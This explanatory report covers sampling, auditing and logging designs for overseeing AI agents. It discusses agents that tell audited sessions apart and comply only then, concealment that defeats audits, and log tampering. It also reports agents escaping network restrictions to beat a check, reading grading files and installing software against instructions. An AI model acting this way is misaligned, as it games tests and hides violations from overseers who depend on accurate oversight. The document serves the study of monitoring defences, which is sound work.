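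Engineers call this aliasing. A fast cycle sampled too slowly looks like a slow one, which is also why a wagon wheel on film can seem to turn backwards. Recording a smooth cycle accurately takes more than two samples per cycle, and capturing a short burst within the cycle takes many more. In the example, the snapshots still give the correct share of time, since the job appears in ten of every 61 snapshots and runs for ten of every 61 seconds. If the cycle were exactly 60 seconds, even that share would be wrong.

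Programmers know the problem from sampling profilers, tools that interrupt a program at regular intervals and note which function is running. Suppose a timer starts a function every ten milliseconds, and the function runs for one millisecond. A profiler that also samples every ten milliseconds will report that the function takes up either all of the program's time or none. Programmers therefore often sample 99 times a second instead of 100. The samples then move through the cycle in small steps, and about ten of the 99 land on the function, which is the correct share. But a function that started 99 times a second would be mismeasured in the same way.

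### Random moments and Wolff's result

Random timing avoids having to guess which cycles a system contains. The purest form is a Poisson schedule, where every second has the same chance of containing a snapshot, no matter how long ago the last one was. If snapshots come once every T seconds on average, the chance that a gap lasts longer than x seconds is

e^(−x/T)

Ronald Wolff, an operations researcher, proved in 1982 that observations on such a schedule give correct averages over time. As observations accumulate, the fraction in which a system is in a given state approaches the same limit as the fraction of time the system spends in that state.

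The proof assumes that the system does not anticipate snapshots, meaning that at any moment the times of future snapshots are independent of everything the system has done so far. The system may still react to past snapshots. Suppose each snapshot slows the machine for the next two seconds. If snapshots come exactly every minute, the machine is slow 3.3% of the time, but it has always recovered by the next snapshot, so no snapshot records it as slow. On a Poisson schedule with the same average rate, some snapshots fall within two seconds of the previous one, just often enough for the records to show the correct share.

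Ordinary engineering choices can make the timing of checks depend on the behaviour being checked. A monitoring program that waits until the machine is idle before taking a sample will always record it as idle. Some profilers can interrupt a program only where it is safe to pause, so their samples cluster at those points. An agent that knew when the next snapshot was coming could also create this dependence by changing its behaviour in time for it.

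Random timing doesn't remove length bias, because a snapshot is still more likely to catch a long event than a short one. It also has a drawback. The table shows the chance of catching an event that starts at a random moment, under three schedules with the same average number of snapshots.

| Duration of event | Exactly every 60 seconds | One random moment per minute | Poisson, one a minute on average |
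|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 47.9% | 39.3% |
| 60 seconds | 100% | 83.3% | 63.2% |
| 600 seconds | 100% | 100% | 99.995% |

Snapshots taken at random times, on a Poisson schedule, sometimes fall close together and leave long gaps in which an event can be missed. If events start at random, a fixed schedule therefore catches more of them. For the job that runs at the top of the hour, a Poisson schedule would have a 98.2% chance of catching at least one of the day's 24 runs.

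Planners of physical inspections also want unpredictable gaps between visits. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes a program that schedules five inspectors so that each site is visited once every five days on average. The program rejects any plan whose gaps between visits fail a statistical test of fit to the exponential distribution, which a Poisson schedule would produce. This is meant to make the plan "memoryless", so that the chance of an inspection at any moment doesn't depend on how many have already happened.

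### When an agent can tell which sessions are audited

Unlike a scheduled job, an agent might behave differently because someone is checking. This could bias estimates made with inverse-probability weighting, which requires selection for audit to be independent of behaviour once the selection probabilities are accounted for. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) works out how wrong the estimate can be when an agent can tell, before it acts, whether a session will be audited.

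Suppose a company audits a random share ε of sessions and counts each violation it finds as 1/ε violations. Let a be the violation rate in audited sessions and u the rate in the others. The auditors find violations in εa of all sessions, so after weighting the estimate averages a. The true rate is εa + (1 − ε)u. The estimate is therefore too low by

(1 − ε)(u − a)

Now let D measure how well the agent can tell the two kinds of session apart. It is the largest difference in behaviour between them that any decision rule could produce from what the agent has seen so far. It is zero if audited sessions look exactly like the rest and one if the agent always knows. Since u − a can't exceed D, the estimate can be too low by up to

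(1 − ε)D

An agent that used everything it saw would reach this limit. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simulation of 500 sessions, in which the company audits 20% of sessions and the agent is told whether each session has been drawn for audit. The agent committed a violation in 79.2% of sessions, but the estimated violation rate was 0.0%, with a 95% upper limit of 6.1%.

Auditing more sessions is an expensive way to fix this. With D equal to one, the company would have to audit 95% of sessions to be sure the estimate was no more than five percentage points too low. If D were 0.05, the shortfall would be less than five points at any audit rate above zero.

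### The gap with a real model

The simulated agent was built to show the worst case. The researchers also tested a real agent, GPT-4.1-mini, on office tasks, with some of the material containing planted instructions to do something prohibited. They deliberately made audited sessions recognisable, and the planted text told the model to refrain from the violation in those sessions. Across all 560 combinations of task and planted instruction, the model committed the violation in 22.1% of unaudited sessions and 14.6% of audited ones.

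That gap of 7.5 percentage points is far below the theoretical maximum of 100. At an audit rate of 20%, the estimate would be 14.6%, six points below the true violation rate of 20.6%.

A six-point difference is still enough to invalidate a statistical guarantee. When Zhu and colleagues resampled these results into 400 simulated runs of 4,000 sessions, the 95% upper limit was at or above the unaudited violation rate in only 0.7% of runs, compared with 99.3% when the agent couldn't tell which sessions were audited. More auditing made the guarantee fail sooner. The limit fell below the true rate after about 4,900 sessions with 5% of sessions audited, and after about 1,600 with 20% audited. The extra audits narrowed the interval faster than they reduced the error, so overseers would become confident in a wrong estimate sooner.

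A live run of 4,000 sessions had a similar result. The upper limit ended at 19.0%, below the actual rate of 20.5%, whereas it stayed above the actual rate throughout a parallel run with audits the agent couldn't recognise. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the researchers chose this analysis afterwards. The result of their preregistered comparison was only the second-best of its possible outcomes.

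None of this shows that models look for audits unprompted. In one test, the audits were recognisable but the planted text didn't mention them. Among the 136 combinations where the model was most susceptible, violations fell from 83.1% to 75.7%, which wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They say that spontaneous or timing-based exploitation by a real model has not been established. The sessions were also separate, so the study can't show whether an agent would learn about audits over time. GPT-4.1-mini is also much weaker than the models companies now use as agents.

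The simplest protection is to draw the sample after the action is complete, when the agent can no longer change its behaviour in response. Most offline monitoring at AI companies works on stored records, so it should be less exposed to this problem than a check that runs before the action. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that sampled checks before an action are mostly proposals so far. Where a company needs them, because the evidence won't survive the action or a person has to approve it, it can raise its upper limit by (1 − ε)D. The value of D has to come from the system's design, since tests can only establish a minimum. If the design keeps D below 0.05 and the company audits 20% of sessions, it has to add four percentage points. That may be tolerable when 20% of sessions contain violations, but it makes the limit useless when 0.1% do.

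Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, argue that the difficulty begins in training. Reinforcement learning can reward or penalise only behaviour that somebody scores. A model that complies only when it might be observed therefore gets the same scores as one that always complies, and no training data can distinguish the two. The argument seems right, but an agent that complies whenever it might be observed is harmless if it can never rule out observation. Secret random audits are meant to create that situation. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses a related design, in which an AI can't tell whether a task is real or a test. This uncertainty could lead misaligned systems to reveal themselves in some tests and to behave well in real tasks.

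### Deterrence and concealment

If agents respond to checks, a company could use rare checks to deter violations as well as to count them. The economics of enforcement has a standard condition for this. Misconduct doesn't pay if the chance of an audit, q, multiplied by the sanction, S, exceeds the gain, G:

qS > G

If an agent gains 10 from misbehaving and auditors check 1% of sessions, any sanction above 1,000 is enough to deter it. Inspectors of people can't make audits as rare as they like, because people's wealth limits how much they can be fined. But Gans and Holden (2026) point out in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that the provider of an AI agent writes its training objective and can set the size of the penalties in it.

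Their model adds the possibility of hiding a violation. The following is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose that concealment costs the agent c and leaves evidence in only a share s of audits. A concealed violation pays if

G − c − qsS > 0

With a gain of 10, a concealment cost of 2, evidence in 40% of audits and an audit rate of 1%, rare audits can still deter the violation, but the sanction has to exceed 2,000, compared with 1,000 without concealment. If concealment removes all the evidence, s is zero and the sanction drops out of the formula. The agent then benefits from the violation whenever the gain exceeds the concealment cost, however large the sanction. Only a smaller gain or a higher concealment cost can change that, as Gans and Holden also conclude from the full model.

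In the same example, auditing can distort its own results. Suppose the sanction is only 500, too weak to deter the violation. At an audit rate of 0.5%, hiding would reduce the expected sanction by 1.5 but cost 2, so the agent doesn't hide, and auditors find 0.5% of violations. If the company doubles the audit rate to 1%, hiding saves 3, so the agent starts to hide. It breaks the rules as often as before, but auditors now find only 0.4% of violations (1% × 40%). The number they find falls by a fifth, which the company could easily mistake for a sign that the extra audits had worked.

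Rare random audits deter every type of agent in the model if three assumptions hold: some evidence survives concealment, the agent can't learn in advance which actions will be audited, and the provider can make the penalties large enough. According to Market Business News, the result is theoretical, and the paper doesn't test its proposed controls in a company's working systems. The paper also hasn't been peer reviewed. The third assumption looks the weakest, because writing a large penalty into a training objective doesn't guarantee that the trained model will weigh it as a calculating agent would.

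Gans and Holden apply the model to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were meant to exploit particular weaknesses and submit the answer strings this revealed. Many already had the answers by unauthorised means, but a published description of the test led them to expect a check on their methods. They kept attacking other systems to find a way to defeat that check, and some tried to make the record of their commands misleading. OpenAI's grading program contained no such check. Expecting oversight changed the agents' behaviour, but much of the change was an effort to conceal what they had done.

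The model also implies that agents should get credit for stopping when a task is impossible. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for apparent success and nothing for admitting failure. If the worst penalty for cheating is losing the 10, the agent is never worse off for cheating. If it instead gets 4 for stopping, cheating is worthwhile only if it expects to get away with it at least 40% of the time. Adding a penalty beyond the lost reward would lower the audit rate needed to deter cheating.

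Real models may not all respond to oversight in the same way. *Oversight is Not Compliance* had language models set prices in a repeated market with two sellers, where both could profit by keeping prices high. It compared logging, a single request to revise a price, and a veto. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 down to the competitive price, and the revision request pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under all three forms of oversight. A company that tuned its audits on one model would have to check whether they still worked after switching to another.

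### When predictable reviews are better

Predictable checks are a problem when they let an agent work out which actions will go unchecked. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a proposed design for managing long-running AI agents, randomises which of an agent's claims it checks, on the grounds that predictable audits are no better than none if the agent is trying to game them. This is too strong as a general rule. If a company reviews every irreversible action, its reviews are perfectly predictable, but no irreversible action goes unchecked.

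A predictable review can also work because what it looks for changes slowly. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality is either high or low and changes at random times. Effort makes high quality more likely, but only the firm can see its effort. An inspection costs the regulator money and publicly reveals the firm's current quality without error. The firm earns more when the public thinks well of it, and there are no fines. The regulator commits to an inspection policy in advance and wants the firm to make full effort all the time.

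Effort today pays off only if the resulting quality lasts until the next inspection. The firm therefore makes full effort if, at every moment, the average of

e^(−(r + λ)w)

is at least some threshold z, where w is the wait until the next inspection, r is the rate at which the firm discounts future income, λ is the rate at which quality changes, and z rises with the cost of effort.

Suppose r + λ is 1 per year and z is 0.5. With fixed dates, the incentive is weakest just after an inspection, when the wait is longest, and the condition requires an inspection every 8.3 months, or 1.44 a year. With random inspections at a constant rate, the expected wait is always the same, so the firm has the same incentive every day. An average of one inspection a year is enough, about 31% fewer than with fixed dates. The fixed schedule wastes money because inspections have to be frequent enough to maintain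 the incentive when it is weakest, which gives the firm more incentive than it needs at every other time.

Fixed inspection dates work better when the regulator mainly wants information. Quality has probably not changed a week after an inspection, so the regulator would learn little by inspecting again that soon, as sometimes happens under a purely random policy. Varas and colleagues find that periodic reviews are best when information is very valuable and the firm needs little encouragement, for instance because it cares about quality anyway. They give the example of aircraft, which American regulators require operators to check at set intervals, whereas restaurant hygiene inspections are typically random.

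When both purposes matter, the best policy can be a mixture. After each inspection, the firm gets a break of fixed length. When the break ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times, at a constant rate. With the numbers above and a three-month break, it would inspect about 28% of firms as soon as the break ended. The total would be about 1.04 inspections per firm per year, so avoiding the least informative inspections would require very few extra ones.

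Other models divide in a similar way. Wong (2022), in *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, considers a case where the principal can't use payments, such as a medical board overseeing a physician. Poisson monitoring is again best, but if the board insists on full effort, the checks become rarer and more informative the longer nothing bad emerges. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, find instead that fixed inspection cycles achieve the highest possible compliance when agents can report their own lapses. The principal suspends these cycles while an agent is reporting that it doesn't comply.

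A limited number of random visits lies in between. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a classic model in which an inspector spreads a few visits over many periods and the inspected party can count them. If the inspector can commit to a randomised plan, the inspected party obeys the law as long as visits remain. A Poisson schedule has no last visit, so that protection never runs out.

These models fit some kinds of monitoring better than others. A mistaken access permission persists, much like a firm's quality. An administrator who checks permissions on the first of each month mainly wants to learn what they are, so a fixed date is defensible. A command that runs for a fraction of a second leaves nothing for a later inspection to find unless it has a lasting effect. Reputation drives the incentives in the model by Varas and colleagues, but it matters more to the company that develops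 an agent than to the agent.

The choice between random and periodic reviews has practical consequences for people who inspect AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a predictable schedule gives a developer time to select documents or influence how staff behave. Reviews that follow an event, such as a material change in risk, depend on the developer to report it, and the developer and inspectors may disagree about whether it warrants a review. Unannounced visits avoid both problems, and inspectors of nuclear material, drug factories and food businesses already use them. Inspectors can also combine these approaches, using periodic reviews as a regular baseline.

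## Recording every action instead of sampling the clock

Event-triggered recording avoids length bias because the recorder runs whenever an agent acts. It is as likely to catch a 50-millisecond command as a ten-minute job. Engineers can put the recorder at the gateway through which the agent calls its tools, in the operating system of the machine the agent runs on, or in both.

### At the gateway

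Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for listing tools and calling them. The protocol has no built-in audit trail by default, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use it. Companies can add one at a gateway, which *GatewayBench* (2026) describes as a single endpoint between the agent and the servers that run its tools. A recorded call goes through four steps:

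1. The agent sends a request that names a tool and gives its arguments.
2. The gateway notes the time, the agent and the request, and checks whether its rules allow the call.
3. It forwards the request to the tool's server or refuses it.
4. It records the outcome and passes the result back to the agent.

The recorder in *Epistemic Guard* (2026) distinguishes four outcomes of a tool call: the tool finishes normally, runs and reports an error, rejects the request before running, or crashes partway through. A crash matters most for irreversible actions, because a deletion may have gone through even if the agent never got a reply. The log therefore marks such a call as executed.

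Gateways often protect their logs with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint computed from the entry before it. An auditor who replays the chain can detect a removed or back-dated entry, as *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) explains for its own log. But deleting the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid, and anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every fingerprint. Overseers can guard against both by regularly copying the latest fingerprint to a machine the agent can't reach.

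Recording every action takes little time or space. In *Governed MCP* (2026), where the gateway runs in memory that the agent can't access, writing a chained record takes 0.73 microseconds. About 30,000 records fit in four megabytes, or roughly 140 bytes each. They are this small partly because they store a fingerprint of the arguments instead of the arguments themselves. Overseers could use the fingerprint to confirm a guess about what the agent asked for, but they couldn't read the request from it.

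A complete log can still be hard to use. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an example from regulated finance in which the logs contained the tool calls, but auditors starting from one applicant's case couldn't find the calls behind the decision. The solution was to include a case number in every call, which meant updating every tool that didn't accept one.

The gateway misses any action that doesn't pass through it and records little of what happens inside a tool. If an agent uses a tool to run a script, the gateway records one call, whether the script prints the date or uploads a folder of passwords.

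### In the operating system

A program opens files, starts other programs and connects to other computers by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A recorder attached to these calls can therefore log what a script does, whoever wrote it.

Suppose an agent writes and runs a script that uploads a password file. The kernel starts a process for the script, opens the file, connects to the outside server and ends the process. The recorder writes an entry for each step. The entries identify the process and the one that started it, so overseers can trace the upload back to the agent even if the script ran for only a few milliseconds.

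*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a recorder, built with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. In the test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read it. An ordinary application trace lost the connection at that point. The kernel recorder marked the file, passed the mark to the program that read it, and reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs. The researchers designed the chain themselves, so the test shows that the method works but not how often agents produce such chains.

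Recording made a demanding artificial workload take 0.2% to 3.5% longer. It missed some faster ways of reading and writing files, including memory mapping, which lets a program change a file without a separate system call each time. Cui and colleagues also record only successful operations, so the log omits blocked attempts to open forbidden files, which overseers would probably want to know about.

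A system-call log also doesn't show why an agent acted, and it shows little of what happens on other computers. When PocketOS's database was deleted, such a log would have shown a connection to Railway but probably not the encrypted request to delete a volume. *AgentSight* (2025) also intercepts the agent's traffic with its model, so that overseers can compare the intent expressed there with what the machine did.

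### What AgentSpy found

*AgentSpy* runs an agent in a small virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it starts. Fixed rules, not a language model, then summarise which commands ran, which files they used and which computers they contacted. The researchers tested it on 77 tasks using the Codex agent with three different models, running each task three times per model.

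The researchers give examples of activity missing from the agents' own traces, but no total. In one run, an agent was looking for invented references in a bibliography. Its trace contains a single action, a short piece of code, but the system log shows 35 connections to Crossref, a publication database, to look up seven titles. In an attack constructed as an illustration, the trace shows one script that finished successfully, while the system log shows that the script opened a private key and contacted an unapproved server.

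The percentages in the paper measure what the tasks' tests missed, not what the traces omitted. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test. The agent did something unrelated to the task in 16 of these (18%), including 6 (7%) where it read the files used to grade it. In 15 (17%), it reached the result without using some or all of the guidance supplied with the task. Some of this behaviour would also have been visible in the traces.

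In a second test, scripts supplied to the agent contained five kinds of hidden attack. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs, and the rules flagged 14 of these, with no false alarms in the 32 runs without harmful behaviour. All four misses involved the same attack, which added a hostile address to a project's settings in Git, a tool for storing and sharing code. No rule applied because the agent never sent anything to that address, but the setting could have caused harm later.

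The recorder didn't significantly slow the agents down. However, each comparison used only ten runs with recording and ten without, and run times varied so much that only a large slowdown would have shown up. The median run was faster with the recorder on in eight of the 12 comparisons, almost certainly by chance.

### Why complete capture doesn't end sampling

A company that captures every action still has to decide which records to keep and which to review. Bare records are easy to store, since 10 million of them at 140 bytes each take up only 1.4 gigabytes. Full traces are much larger, and a person or an automated system has to read them.

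*The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022) argues that in large web services, generating trace data takes few resources and most of the overhead comes from collecting it centrally. It proposes leaving the data on the machines that produce it and collecting a trace only if a trigger later marks it as unusual. This is riskier with agents, because an agent with access to the machine might delete the data before it is collected.

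Some of the most detailed figures on storage and cost come from robotics. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes a system that records and reviews robots' attempts at tasks such as stacking cubes. The raw recording of an attempt, mostly video, averages 72.6 mebibytes. The structured record of what happened and how it was reviewed averages 68 kibibytes, about a thousandth as much. Model calls to review 30 attempts cost $11.60, or about 39 cents per attempt.

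Software agents produce mostly text, which takes up less space, but reading all of it can still be expensive. Inspecting every action in 100,000 sessions would cost about $14,300, compared with about $4,400 for the selective auditing method that Zhang, Yang and Xu tested. These estimates assume a price of $3 per million tokens and the token use measured in their test.

People's time is even scarcer. Operators in the robotics study needed 59 minutes to review 30 attempts by hand and 9.4 minutes with the system's help. At those rates, reviewing 100,000 agent sessions would take about 3,300 hours by hand or 520 hours with the system. Long agent sessions would probably take more time to review than a short video of a robot arm.

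### Choosing traces after they are complete

Tail-based sampling means choosing whether to keep a trace after all or most of it has arrived, whereas head-based sampling means choosing at the start. *Sampling*, from the documentation for the widely used open-source tracing system OpenTelemetry, gives examples of tail-based rules, such as keeping every trace that contains an error, every unusually slow trace, and a larger share of traces from newly installed software.

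The sampler has to hold each trace until it decides whether to keep it. All parts of a trace must reach the same machine, and adding or removing machines can leave some traces incomplete, as *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (2021) points out. A busy system may need dozens or hundreds of machines for this. If they can't keep up, the sampler may have to fall back on a simpler method.

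The sampler's default settings may not suit agents. In a 2022 guide, OpenTelemetry gave a default wait of 30 seconds from the start of a trace before deciding whether to keep it. The median agent run in the AgentSpy test took 103 seconds with the fastest model and 413 with the slowest, so a sampler with that setting would usually decide long before the agent finished. To base the decision on the whole session, a company would have to wait for it to end, and in some cases store hours of actions until then.

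A more basic weakness is that the sampler keeps only what matches its rules. *Gleaner* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that finished successfully and at normal speed, although a message inside it reported a critical configuration error. A sampler that checks only status and speed would discard it. The request that deleted PocketOS's database was also valid and successful. A rule that looks for errors might have kept the session because of the earlier failed login, but not because of the deletion.

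Gleaner also reads the messages inside each trace and is designed to keep a varied selection. In tests with 161 deliberately introduced faults, diagnostic programs found the cause more accurately from the 1% of traces Gleaner kept than from all of them. Removing thousands of near-identical healthy traces can evidently make a fault easier to find.

The same selection would mislead anyone estimating how common faults are. *UniSage* (2025), which describes another tail sampler, calls the method "inherently biased toward informative samples". Suppose 100 of 1,000 sessions contain an error, and a company keeps all of these plus a random 25% of the rest. Errors then appear in 31% of the stored sessions instead of 10%. Inverse-probability weighting can correct this, but not if the company keeps only the sessions with errors.

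### Harm without a recognisable event

Every recorder depends on a definition of an event, and some harm doesn't fit any reasonable definition. Suppose an agent gives one more person access to a customer folder every working day. The log contains every change, but each looks routine, so no rule raises an alarm. After a month, 20 more people can read the folder. Comparing the access list with last month's would reveal all 20.

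Some changes involve no action, such as a security certificate expiring or a disk filling up with files that the agent had good reason to create. The hostile Git address is slightly different, because the agent did act but the harm would have come later. The address would stay in the settings until somebody removed it, so even a daily comparison of the settings would probably find it.

An omission leaves no record. If an agent stops making the nightly backup, the log has no entry for it, which is also what happens if the recorder fails. AgentSpy therefore distinguishes prohibitions from obligations. A single system call can prove that an agent broke a prohibition, such as one against reading private keys. Overseers can be certain that an agent failed to meet an obligation only when the run ends, and they have to write down beforehand what they expect. For the backup, they could set an alarm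 that goes off at 3 a.m. unless a new backup file exists.

RoboLineage records the robot continuously, and a vision model examines short windows of the recording. Most windows are triggered by events, such as the gripper closing, an object being touched or the arm stopping. Periodic and "heartbeat" windows cover the times when none of these happens. If the model is slow or fails, the recording continues and the system marks the window for review.

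It also takes a final look after the robot has let go and the object has had time to settle, because a cube can slide off a stack after the last recorded action. In a test on 500 attempts, the full system judged success or failure correctly 96% of the time. Without the final look and the extra attention to the end of each attempt, accuracy fell to 89%, and the share of bad attempts accepted as training data rose from 2.1% to 6.2%. This is good evidence for checking the final state, but we can't tell how much the event triggers helped because the study had no direct comparison between event-triggered and evenly spaced windows.

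### A combined design

Overseers of software agents could combine four methods. The studies above tested some of them separately, but not the whole combination.

| Part | Main task | What it would miss alone |
|---|---|---|
| Record of every action, outside the agent's control | Capture brief actions and show which agent took them | Omissions, slow changes and harm in records nobody reviews |
| Periodic checks of the system's state | Find lasting changes, whatever caused them | Effects that disappear between checks |
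| Certainty selection | Examine every irreversible action before it runs | Actions wrongly classed as reversible |
| Random review with logged probabilities | Estimate how much harm the other parts miss | Most harmful actions that happen only once |

The gateway and the operating system should label their records with the same session number and send them immediately to a machine on which the agent has no account. Cui and colleagues' recorder can be trusted only while the agent does not control the kernel, so an agent with full administrator rights might be able to switch it off. A short "still running" message every minute would let overseers tell an idle agent from a broken or disabled recorder.

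The state checks should cover access lists, scheduled jobs, backups and important settings. Overseers can then try to trace each change since the previous check to a logged action. A change they can't trace may mean that an agent is running outside the recorder's coverage, as Anthropic's unlogged sub-agent was.

Certainty selection works best at the gateway, which can hold a request until a person or a monitoring model approves it. An agent could bypass the gateway by putting the deletion in a script. The company can prevent that by keeping the passwords and access tokens for its production systems at the gateway, so a script can't delete anything on those systems by itself.

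Overseers should draw the random sample from the whole log, including actions that the rules cleared, after the actions are complete. They also need to store each action's probability of selection, because review rates change. Suppose reviewers find ten harmful actions in the first half of a month at a 5% review rate, and ten in the second half at 1%. Dividing each count by its review rate gives the correct estimate, 200 + 1,000 = 1,200 harmful actions. If both halves had the same number of actions and overseers had stored only the average rate of 3%, they would estimate about 667.

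Sampling rates can also change automatically with the workload. *Software Runtime Monitoring with Adaptive Sampling Rate to Collect Representative Samples* (Mertz and Nunes, 2023) describes the default rule of AWS X-Ray, Amazon's tracing service, which recorded the first request in each second and 5% of any others. This rule records every request from a program that makes one a second, but only about 6% of requests from a program that makes 101 a second. It would therefore record a much smaller share of an agent's actions when the agent is stuck in a fast, destructive loop than when it is working normally.

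When an agent in the university laboratory installed software against instructions, the action record would have included the command that skipped the confirmation prompt. If the laboratory had required explicit approval for any action that overwrites its registry of add-ons, the gateway could have blocked the installation.
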